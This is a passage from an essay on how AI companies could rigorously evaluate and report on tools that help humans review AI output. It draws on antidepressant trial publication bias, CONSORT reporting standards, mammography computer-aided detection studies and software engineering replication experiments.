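The tool prevents about three bugs per 1,000 pull requests. A before-and-after comparison would put the figure at six, because it would include improvement that teams still waiting for the tool also made, perhaps thanks to better coding models. The company would need many teams to measure a difference of this size reliably, because pull requests from the same team aren't independent, just as 1,000 judgments by 20 reviewers are worth far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. It would also have to wait long enough for bugs to surface.

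*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) shows that companies can run randomized trials on their own staff. They can also avoid some of METR's difficulties by having the tool automatically review everything a team submits, so that nobody can hold back particular tasks. People on teams still waiting for the tool may still use another AI reviewer on their own.

A company may be unwilling to withdraw a tool that everyone already has, especially if it regards the tool as a safeguard. It could instead run the tool on every pull request but, for a random half, hide the comments until the human reviewer has finished, then show them to the reviewer before anyone merges the code. Suppose the hidden comments identify 100 real errors, and reviewers had already reported 70 of them. The tool would have added 30 catches in that half, even if all 100 counted toward its acceptance rate.

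## Plans and results on the record: the practice of clinical trials

A company that runs an experiment like the one with hidden comments can still decide whether to share the result after seeing it. Drug companies were in the same position for decades. They paid for the trials of their own products, held the data, and chose which trials to write up and which results to emphasize. A doctor who read every published article could still get a false picture, because many trials with disappointing results were never published. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Medicine has since adopted several rules against it, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

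### What the regulator saw

Normally nobody can count the unpublished studies. But a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which analyzes the results itself. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), a team led by Erick Turner used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants as a complete list of trials, then looked for each trial in the journals.

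| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A reader of the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA analyzed 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) successful. The drugs' average benefit was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner's team could not tell whether the companies had withheld the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

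The 11 trials in the fourth column matter as much as the missing ones. Their results reached the public, but in a form that made failed or doubtful trials look successful. One way to do this is outcome switching, which can mislead readers even when every number in the article is accurate. It means planning to judge a trial by one measure and then presenting another as the main result.

### Why the main outcome has to be fixed in advance

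Outcome switching works because each extra measure gives luck another chance. Suppose a company tests a useless oversight tool on five outcomes: recall, precision, time, graders' preferences and reviewers' confidence. If each outcome has a 5% chance of a false success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.77 = 23%

Analyzing beginners and experts separately turns five outcomes into ten, and the chance rises to 40%. With 20 outcomes it is 64%.

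Real outcomes aren't independent, so the true figure would differ somewhat. For example, a reviewer who reports more problems tends to have higher recall and lower precision. Many studies also use a two-sided test, which splits the 5% equally between false benefits and false harms. The chance of at least one false benefit among five outcomes is then about 12%, still nearly five times the 2.5% for a single outcome.

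The simplest solution is to name one main outcome before collecting data and treat the rest as secondary. A company that cares equally about all five can instead require stronger evidence for each. Testing each outcome at the 1% significance level lowers the chance of at least one false success to 4.9%.

When OpenAI evaluated CriticGPT, it reported graders' preferences instead of the share of bugs the tool found. Only a dated plan could show outsiders whether OpenAI had intended from the start to judge the tool that way.

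### The remedies, and what each prevents

Pre-registration means publishing a dated record of a study's planned outcomes and analysis before collecting the data. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005, and researchers now have to enter a trial in a public registry before they enroll the first patient. Anyone can then see that the trial existed even if its results never appear, and readers can check whether the article reports the same main outcome as the registry entry.

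Registering a trial doesn't force anyone to report its results, so a 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly, whether or not a journal publishes them.

The article itself can still leave out what readers need. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials that first appeared in 1996, is meant to prevent this. The latest version, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items and a new section on open science. An extension called CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) explain them in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Several items from the two lists would suit a study of an oversight tool:

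| Checklist | What it asks for | What an AI company would report |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Where to find the protocol and analysis plan | The dated plan, including the rule for matching comments to the answer key |
| CONSORT | Important changes after the start, with reasons | Any outcome that the company added later, and why |
| CONSORT | How many people were assigned, analyzed and lost in each group | Reviewers and reviews that the company dropped, by condition |
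| CONSORT | What each group actually received | Whether unassisted reviewers used another AI tool |
| CONSORT-AI | The version of the software, and whether it changed during the trial | The exact model, instructions and settings |
| CONSORT-AI | The expertise users needed, and how the output fed into decisions | Reviewers' training, and what they could do with the tool's comments |
| CONSORT-AI | Any analysis of the software's errors, or a reason for not doing one | Results on items where the tool was wrong |
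| CONSORT-AI | Whether and how others can get access to the software | Whether outsiders can still run the tested version |

The CriticGPT paper would have failed on basic CONSORT items, such as the number of participants. But a company could meet every item and still have run a poor study. CONSORT covers reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality. Full reporting would not fix a weak baseline, but it would let readers see the weakness.

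The last remedy is access to patient-level data, meaning each patient's results without the patient's name. Under CONSORT, researchers should now state where and how others can get these data and the analysis code. While the other remedies show whether researchers followed their plan, this one lets outsiders check whether the analysis was right and whether the published summary left out harms.

### How far the rules work

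Reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with about a tenth of those for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit was about half as large, at 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

However, eight of the 15 negative trials still had no accurate article, while all 15 positive trials had one. For one drug, vilazodone, both positive trials appeared in journals but none of the five negative ones did. The paper also lists no registry number for those five, so a doctor searching the registry would not have found them either. Because the study covers only four drugs of one type, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new rules.

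Registered plans also do little good if nobody compares them with the results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT. The researchers looked up the planned outcomes for each of the 67 trials, compared them with the outcomes reported in the article, and wrote to the journal about any discrepancy. If an article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons to change a plan.

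Even by that lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 unplanned outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

These figures measure departures from the plan, not wrong conclusions, and some departures were probably harmless. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of studies on the same problem. In the median study, 31% of trials had discrepancies in their main outcomes. Where researchers could check the effect on statistical significance, switching outcomes had favored significant results in about half the trials. The reviewers considered that an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything a trial had measured.

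The journals' responses are more discouraging than the error rate. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the ones it accepted. Some editors didn't seem to know that CONSORT allows changes as long as the authors declare them. When journals adopt a rule but don't enforce it, readers wrongly assume that someone has checked for compliance.

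Enforcement of the AI checklist looks no stronger. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 medical AI trials published after CONSORT-AI came out. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published them explicitly endorsed or required the checklist. The median trial met 90% of the requirements, but the items researchers most often left out included the software version, access to the tool or its code, and a reference to the protocol, all of which an outsider needs to check a claim.

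The COMPare team took between one and seven hours to check each trial. It put its working for every trial online, which let readers find two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had reported. If an AI company published a handful of studies a year and had also published its plans for them, an outsider could check a year's studies the same way in a few days.

### When outsiders reanalyzed a company's data

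The best-known case of outside reanalysis concerns a bone-growth protein that Medtronic, a medical device maker, sold for use in spinal surgery. Early articles on company-sponsored trials reported few or no complications from the protein. After other surgeons challenged those articles in 2011, Medtronic agreed to give Yale University the patient-level data and to pay for independent reviews. Yale chose two teams, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately on the same data.

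Both teams published their findings in 2013. They agreed that patients who received the protein did little or no better than those who had the usual bone graft, and that the protein might carry additional risks. The Oregon team also concluded that the early articles had misrepresented the protein's benefits and harms. The York team found that bones fused more often with the protein, although this barely reduced patients' pain. The Oregon team, however, found similar results for both treatments. With two teams' findings to compare, readers could see which conclusions depended on the choice of method.

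Medtronic cooperated only after years of sales and a public dispute, so the case is weak evidence that companies will volunteer their data. It does show that a company can pay for a credible review if someone else picks the reviewers and the company can't stop them from publishing. An AI company could pay for a review of the individual judgments behind its figures on the same terms.

### Computer aids for reading mammograms

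Medicine also has a long record with something very like an oversight tool. In 1998, the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The radiologist decides whether each mark deserves further tests, much as a programmer decides whether a comment describes a real bug.

The approval followed promising tests on selected mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

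US regulators now require makers of software that finds abnormalities in medical images to show that people read the images better with it, using test methods fixed in advance. Evidence that the software finds abnormalities is not enough. Makers usually run a reader study, in which radiologists interpret past images with known diagnoses, with and without the software. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises makers to have the agency review their plan before they start. It also lists details that can change the result, such as how many marks the software makes and whether they appear during the first reading or after it. Few published studies of oversight tools have met this standard.

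The FDA acknowledges that a reader study still can't easily reproduce the conditions of a clinic. Its sets of images usually contain far more cancers than a clinic would see, and radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, as the study that slipped mammograms into a hospital's ordinary work showed. The alternative is a trial in real clinics, but the FDA accepts that this can be impractical for a rare disease because it would need so many patients.

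#### Two large studies that found no benefit

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities. Seven of the facilities began using the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

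Radiologists used the software to read mammograms from only 156 women with cancer, so the study could have missed a real benefit. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet's group that did report one. In that study, a single radiologist found more cancers with the software and called back only slightly more women.

Lehman and colleagues had much more data, from 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it didn't explain the result. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it.

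Neither study was randomized, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results. Lehman and colleagues also urge caution about the result for the 107 radiologists, because it comes from a subgroup analysis. But together the studies are strong evidence against a large benefit from the software, on which the United States was then spending over $400 million a year.

Lehman and colleagues explain why the laboratory results hadn't carried over to clinics. Early studies measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected images. In a clinic, it would reveal one more cancer per 1,000 women at the most optimistic estimate, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Relying too much on the software may also have done harm, since an earlier experiment found that radiologists were more likely to overlook some visible lesions if the software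 hadn't marked them.

#### The Swedish trial

Newer software has done better in a much stronger test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

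The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is the most eye-catching result, but it was a secondary outcome. The researchers had planned to judge the trial by the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. They wanted to show that this rate was at most 20% higher with AI. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial succeeded because the top of the confidence interval was just below the limit of 1.20. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

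Readers can make this distinction because the trial was registered and the article labels its outcomes. The p-value for the share of cancers caught was 0.031, which would be modest evidence on its own because the researchers examined several secondary outcomes. But other results from the trial support the finding. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without (p = 0.0021). Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

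#### What changed between them

| | US, 1998–2002 | US, 2003–2009 | Sweden, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Seven facilities before and after adoption | Mammograms read with and without the software | Randomly assigned groups |
| Cancers caught with the software | 84.0% | 85.3% | 80.5% |
| Cancers caught without it | 80.4% | 87.3% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared with it | 87.2% | 91.6% | 98.5% |
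| Healthy women correctly cleared without it | 90.2% | 91.4% | 98.5% |

Only the differences within a column are comparable, because the US studies followed women for up to a year and the Swedish trial for about two. Longer follow-up gives missed cancers more time to appear.

Both the software and the way radiologists used it had improved. The older aids marked images but didn't change the rest of the procedure. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the Swedish program used a neural network to estimate each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's findings to help them. The trial tested this procedure as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better marks and how much from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases. A hospital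 that used the same software differently might get a different result.

The benefit may also depend on the kind of task. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that met the review's criteria. Doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%. Checking an AI agent's plan or a long pull request is probably more like open-ended diagnosis than like looking for a tumor on an X-ray, so the Swedish result is weak evidence that oversight tools will help with those checks.

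### What AI companies could adopt cheaply

A dated plan costs almost nothing, because a company has to make most of these decisions before it can run a study anyway. For an invented code reviewer, it could be as short as this:

> We registered this plan on March 2, before we recruited anyone. We will test version 4.1 of the tool and will not change it during the study. Forty reviewers will each check 30 pull requests, half of them with the tool. The main outcome is the share of serious errors listed in the answer key that reviewers find. Precision, minutes per review and graders' preferences are secondary outcomes. We will exclude only reviews interrupted by a technical fault, and will stop after 1,200 reviews whatever the results. We will publish the results by June 30.

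The plan reveals no private code or details of how the tool works. It includes the sentence about stopping because a company that checks its results every week and stops as soon as they look good has many chances to get a good result by luck, as does a company that measures many outcomes. The company could still change the plan if it disclosed the change and explained why.

A list of all the studies a company has run on a tool would be just as cheap. In this invented example, the company ran four studies of equal size and announced the first:

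| Study | Gain in recall, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Payment code | +9 | 1 to 17 |
| Web pages | +2 | −6 to 10 |
| Database code | −1 | −9 to 7 |
| Test scripts | +2 | −6 to 10 |
| All four combined | +3 | −1 to 7 |

The announced gain is three times the average and is the only statistically significant one. The tool might work better on payment code, but four studies with such wide intervals are also likely to differ this much by chance. Readers who saw only the first study couldn't consider that possibility.

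Companies would need a rule about which studies to register, because their engineers may run dozens of quick tests a week and registering every one would be impractical. The FDA's complete record of antidepressant trials is similarly limited to mid-stage and late-stage trials on patients and doesn't include every laboratory experiment. An AI company could register any study in which people review work with and without the tool, and treat everything else as exploratory. It could also agree to base public claims only on registered studies, so that it couldn't label a study exploratory and then publicize it if the results looked good. If an exploratory test produced a promising result, the company would have to register a plan for a new study and run it before announcing the result.

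A company could still register a plan with easy tasks or a weak baseline. But registration would let critics object before the results were known, when the company would have less reason to defend its choices.

### What does not carry over

Turner's team could count the missing trials only because drug companies had been legally required to give them to the FDA. No regulator receives every study of an oversight tool. If AI companies registered their studies voluntarily, outsiders would notice when a registered study's results weren't reported, but they wouldn't know about unregistered studies.

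AI companies also have less to lose by ignoring the rules. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its product, and its researchers want to publish in journals that can refuse an unregistered trial. An AI company can release a tool without anyone's approval and announce the results on its own website. Large customers could give AI companies some reason to comply by asking for the plan and the list of studies before they buy. Someone would still have to compare the plans with the results, because the COMPare project found many discrepancies even in journals with editors, peer reviewers and a checklist.

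Medical trials are also slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result was published in January 2026. An AI company might replace its tool dozens of times in that time. When Liu and colleagues drew up CONSORT-AI, they discussed software that keeps learning from new data but left it out because they knew of no working examples in health care. Their checklist therefore includes nothing specific on tools that change during a study, except that researchers should record the version and any changes to it.

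### The objection from speed

AI companies can reasonably object that a careful study would describe a tool that no longer exists. If a study takes six months and the tool changes every month, customers will read about a version that is five or six updates old.

But most of the delay in the Swedish trial came from recruiting 106,000 women and waiting about two years for missed cancers to appear. A study with an answer key doesn't need that wait. The study of debt collection cases, for instance, took only one four-hour session. If each of the 1,200 reviews in the invented plan took 50 minutes, about as long as CriticGPT's contractors spent on a critique, the reviews would take 1,000 hours in total, and forty reviewers could finish them in less than a week. Grading would take longer, but registering the plan would add perhaps a day.

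The company can also reuse its plan after a major update, running the same study with new items and reviewers and publishing the results next to the old ones. Between studies, it should say which version it tested and that it hasn't tested the current one with people. This takes one sentence and is better than applying an old figure to a new tool without comment.

The history of mammography gives some support to both sides. Fenton's team noted in 2007 that the manufacturer had updated its software since the period they studied, so the software's supporters could argue that the findings were out of date. Yet Lehman and colleagues found no benefit in a later period either, after radiologists had moved from film to digital images. A decade later, much better software did help. Nobody could have predicted either result just from knowing that the software had changed, so a new version is a reason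 to repeat the test.

A one-week study will miss slow effects, however. Sánchez describes research on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI assistance found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. To find out whether reviewers of AI output lose skill when they use a tool routinely, a company would have to test the same reviewers without it every few months, and put those tests in the plan too.

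## Repeating the study: the practice of software engineering experiments

A registered plan lets outsiders check that a company ran the study it promised to run, but someone has to repeat at least part of the work to find out whether anyone else would get the same answer.

Suppose a company reports that reviewers found 50% of serious errors without its tool and 60% with it. In a reproduction, an outsider runs the company's own analysis on the company's own data. In a reanalysis, the outsider uses the same data but makes different, defensible analytic choices, such as including reviews the company had excluded for being too short. In a replication, another team asks the same question with new data, usually from new reviewers.

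### What a failure of each check shows

If the reproduction gives a gain of 7 points instead of 10, either someone made a mistake or the published description leaves out a step, though the tool may still work. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* covers 25 psychology articles whose authors had earned a badge for making their data public. The researchers reproduced the key numbers in nine articles on their own and in six more with the authors' help, but could not fully reproduce the other ten. Only 5% of the 789 values they checked still differed from the published figures by more than 10%, and the articles' conclusions seemed unaffected. The main cause was unclear reporting of the analysis, which is a good reason to publish the code along with the data.

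A reanalysis can give a different answer even when nobody has made a mistake. A different answer means the result depends on a choice the company made, and readers need to decide whether they would have made the same choice.

A failed replication is the hardest to interpret. Either result may have been luck, the new reviewers may have had more practice, or the second team may have run the study badly. Deciding whether a replication has failed also takes care. Say the original study found a gain of 10 points and the replication found 3, each with a standard error of 4. These results don't contradict each other, even though the original is statistically significant (95% interval 2 to 18) and the replication isn't (−5 to 11). The difference between them is 7 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, so its interval runs from −4 to 18, which includes zero. Averaging the two results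 gives a gain of 6.5 points, with an interval from 1 to 12.

That average may still be too high if the company published its study because the result looked good. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 positive findings from 164 papers. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Under 12 other definitions of success, the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from pooling the original and new evidence, as in the calculation above.

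A finding can pass two of the checks and fail the third. An influential 2011 study reported that psychologists who were unwilling to share their data made more statistical errors. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* reproduced the study's numbers from the original data, then reran the analysis in many defensible ways. The conclusions held in most of them, but data from a later set of papers did not support the finding.

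### The four levels

The 2026 guidelines that supplied the one-sentence template for claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, also grade studies by how far outsiders can check them:

1. **Disclosure.** The researchers report whether they followed each open-science practice, such as registering a plan or sharing data, and how.
2. **Sharing.** They deposit the results of those practices somewhere others can reach and link to them.
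3. **Verification.** An independent party confirms that the deposited material is genuine and complete, that the code runs and produces the reported numbers, and that the plan predates the data.
4. **Repeatability.** Independent teams reproduce the result, reanalyze the data in other ways, and replicate the study with new participants.

A company's claim is supposed to be stronger at each higher level. OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques reaches the second level for its data, because the company released the records of the experiment. The CriticGPT study reaches the first level at best. No study of an oversight tool described so far has fully reached the fourth.

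The guidelines justify the top level with figures from the social sciences. In one large project, 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the project's own paper, reports that at least five analysts independently reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 studies. An estimate counted as a close match if it was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. If reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the tolerance would be only 0.75 points, so a reanalysis that found a gain of 7 points instead of 6 would count as a mismatch. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57% matched.

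The 74% is therefore more useful for deciding whether to believe that a tool helps at all, and the 34% for deciding how much to pay for it. Another 24% of the reanalyses found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The original studies were about people's attitudes and behavior, and nobody knows whether studies of oversight tools would do better.

According to the guidelines, passing one of the three checks is almost no evidence that a study will pass the others. A company that has only had an auditor rerun its code shouldn't say that its result "has been independently confirmed" without specifying which check the auditor made.

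### Experiments on people who read for errors

Software engineers were running experiments on human reviewers long before anyone used AI to help with reviews. In the 1990s, the experiments usually tested a reading technique, which is a set of instructions for finding defects in a document. Researchers faced the same problems as anyone studying an oversight tool, including how to plant errors, find professionals with time to spare, and score what the reviewers wrote. They also tried harder than researchers in most fields to repeat each other's work.

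The best-known of these techniques is perspective-based reading. Three people check a requirements document, which describes what a piece of software should do, and each reads it as someone who will use the document later: a tester, a designer or a user. The reviewer reading as a tester, for example, makes up a test for each requirement and asks whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result. If each perspective exposes different defects, the three reviewers together should find more defects than three people who all read the same way.

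In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested this on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve took part in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others in a second run in June 1995. On the first day, they used their usual technique to review one NASA document and one general document, about either a cash machine or a parking garage. Two days later, they learned one of the perspectives and used it on two more documents. Two graders, who did not know which technique a reviewer had used, scored every review. Real team meetings would have left too few teams to analyze, so the researchers simulated each team by combining the defects that three individuals had found.

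| Run and documents | Defects found by teams, usual technique | Defects found by teams, with perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Anyone with the scores can recalculate the p-values. In the pilot, the 12 reviewers formed two groups of six, one of 924 possible divisions. The researchers calculated the technique's benefit for the real division and for every other one, as if reviewers had swapped groups. If the technique made no difference, the real division would be equally likely to have any rank among the 924. For the general documents, the real division gave the 61st largest benefit, so the p-value is 61 ÷ 924, or 0.066.

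The method can't separate the effect of the new technique from the effect of practice, though, because everyone used the usual technique first. Basili and colleagues knew this, but they ruled out the reverse order because they feared that people who had learned the new technique would carry it over into the usual one. They had no control group because participants cost at least $500 a day each and expected training in return. They suggested that another team repeat the experiment with a group that never learned the new technique.

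The data took about 20 years to reach a wider public. The Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading data analysis* (2015) describes how its author emailed the researchers, received the original files from one of them, Filippo Lanubile, and put them online with code. The release depended on one person keeping two files all that time. A company's files may disappear much sooner, when a team reorganizes or a contractor leaves.

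### Mixed results

Software engineering researchers themselves complained that their field seldom repeated experiments. *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments*, by Basili, Shull and Lanubile, gives the example of a 1976 study by Basili and a colleague, which tested whether disciplined teams of programmers work more cheaply and make fewer errors. The study was rigorous, but it used students, and nobody checked whether the result held for professionals or for teams organized in another way. The paper proposes running experiments in families, where each new study keeps most of the previous design and deliberately changes part of it, such as the reviewers' experience or the kind of document. If the result differs, the change is probably the cause.

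To let others repeat their experiments, teams shared laboratory packages containing the documents, lists of planted defects, training material and forms. Other researchers then repeated the reading experiments in several countries, with mixed results.

In one experiment, 18 professionals checked design diagrams instead of requirements. Teams using perspectives found an average of 58% of the defects, a 41% improvement over teams using a checklist. But another experiment, with 30 participants, found no significant difference between the defects that the three perspectives exposed, although a simulation suggested that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences. This casts doubt on the theory behind the technique, because combining the tester and the designer shouldn't help if they find the same defects. There had been a hint of this overlap in the NASA experiment. In the 1995 run,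 reviewers reading the cash machine document as designers found 11 defects, and reviewers with other perspectives also found nine of those.

An earlier, related technique had a similar history. In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Basili reported that giving each reviewer a particular class of defect to look for raised detection by about 35%, while a checklist was no better than no technique. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with professionals and again found a benefit, but teams in Italy and Sweden found none when they repeated it with students.

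The original experiments may still have been right, but a manager who had read only the first report of either technique would have been too confident that it would work in another company. The same applies to a customer who has read only one study of an oversight tool.

### What the packages left out

A second team can follow every written instruction and still run a different experiment. Shull, Mendonca and colleagues had this problem in a joint Brazilian-American project on reading techniques, and illustrated it with two of the project's replications. Even with a well-specified replication package, they had trouble passing on the know-how needed to run the study. The original researchers had not thought to write down some of what they knew, often because it seemed obvious.

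The NASA experiment illustrates how much such knowledge can matter. After the pilot, participants complained that the 27-page NASA documents were too long for one session and that they hadn't practiced on similar documents. Some had worked at their own desks, with telephones ringing. The researchers shortened the documents, added a practice session before each review, and moved everyone to a classroom. They also kept the general description at the start of each document free of errors, so that reviewers had something reliable to check the rest against.

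In the next run, teams using their *usual* technique found 79.3% of the defects in the NASA documents, up from 30.1%. That rise of 49 points came with the changes in the setup, while the new reading technique added 6 points in that run. Different people took part, so skill may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. A team that received the final documents without this history might well cut the practice session to save an afternoon. It could then get results like the pilot's and conclude that the technique doesn't work.

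For an oversight tool, the missing knowledge might be that reviewers ignore the tool's comments until they have seen it catch a real bug, or that the instructions confuse people with smaller screens. A company can record some of this in a log of its pilot studies, including what went wrong and what it changed. It can also film a full session. The second team should run its own small pilot and be able to ask the first team questions.

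### Who does the repeating

Help from the original team has a drawback, because replications by the original researchers tend to agree with their earlier results. In 2018, Martin Shepperd, Nemitari Ajienka and Steve Counsell reviewed 28 articles that reported replications in two areas of software engineering. The odds of confirming the original result were 8.64 times as high when the original researchers took part as when outsiders worked alone. If outsiders confirmed half of the results they tested, that ratio would mean the original researchers confirmed about 90% of theirs.

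This has innocent explanations, since the original researchers know how to run the study and usually change less about it. But they may also repeat their own mistakes or leave a disappointing replication unpublished. We can't tell from the review how much each of these contributes, and 28 articles is a small sample.

An earlier analysis suggests that the research group can affect a study's results more than the method it is testing. In 2014, Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall pooled 600 results from 42 studies of defect prediction, which uses software to estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. The research group explained about 31% of the variation in performance, while the choice of prediction method explained 1.3%.

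Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn and colleagues replied in 2016 that the research group's apparent influence on results was partly an illusion. Each group tends to reuse the same datasets and the same measurements of the code, so a group that happens to use easy data will look good at prediction. When they allowed for this, the group mattered less than the kind of measurements it used. Shepperd's team answered that the reanalysis had used only 21% of their data. When they analysed a larger share, the group still mattered more than the prediction method.

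Researchers disagree about why groups get different results, but either explanation would give an AI company reason to worry. Its own researchers may have habits that favor its tool, and they usually test it on the same codebase with the same pool of contractors. Repeating the study in-house changes none of this. A company that wants to persuade outsiders should give its replication package to a team with different reviewers and, ideally, different tasks. It can answer that team's questions in writing and publish the exchange, so that readers can see how much help the team needed.

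### Badges, standards and what to put in the package

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computer science, now rewards repeatable studies by putting badges on papers. One badge means that the authors have put their materials in a public archive, though it doesn't require anyone to have checked that the materials work. Others mean that independent evaluators have found the materials complete and usable. "Results Reproduced" means that another team obtained the main results partly by using the authors' materials, and "Results Replicated" means that it did so without them. The ACM's terms differ from the ones used here, since a new study with new reviewers and the company's own instructions could earn the "Reproduced" badge. Anyone quoting a badge should say what the second team did.

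The ACM's software engineering group, SIGSOFT, also publishes empirical standards. For each kind of study, including experiments with people, the standards list what paper reviewers should treat as essential, desirable or extraordinary. This helps with a common problem in peer review, where one reviewer rejects a paper for lacking something that another considers optional.

Registered reports go further than pre-registration alone. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and if the plan is good, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *Empirical Software Engineering* has offered registered reports together with several conferences since 2020. AI companies are unlikely to adopt them quickly, perhaps because doing so would commit them to publishing bad results.

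A package for a study of an oversight tool could contain the following:

| Item | What another team can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Every task item, in its faulty and corrected forms | Show new reviewers the same work |
| The answer key and codebook, with a record of every correction | Score new reviews by the same rules |
| Instructions, training material and screens for each group | Give reviewers the same preparation |
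| The program that assigned people and items, with its random seed | Check that the assignment was really random |
| The tool's exact version, prompts and settings | Know what the study tested |
| Every output that the tool produced, including those reviewers didn't see | Repeat the study once the tool has changed |
| The reviews as people wrote them, with each grader's scores | Have other graders score them |
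| The data before any exclusions, with an explanation of each column | Try other defensible analyses |
| The analysis code, with the versions of the software it needs | Reproduce the published numbers |
| The pilot log and a recorded session | Avoid mistakes that the first team has already made |

The guidelines for AI trials call for most of these, along with a license specifying what others may do with the material. They also recommend keeping the code under version control and citing the exact version that produced the results. Otherwise, if the company improves its code after publication, it may be unable to regenerate its own figures.

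For most studies, the first team already has everything in the table except perhaps the log and the recording. The main work is cleaning up this material so that strangers can use it, which is much easier during the study than a year later. Items containing private code or personal data will need other arrangements.

### When the tested version no longer exists

A team that repeated the NASA experiment could use the same reading technique, because it consisted of a few pages of instructions. The same version of an oversight tool is harder to obtain, because the company may have replaced the model behind it since the study or never released the version it tested.

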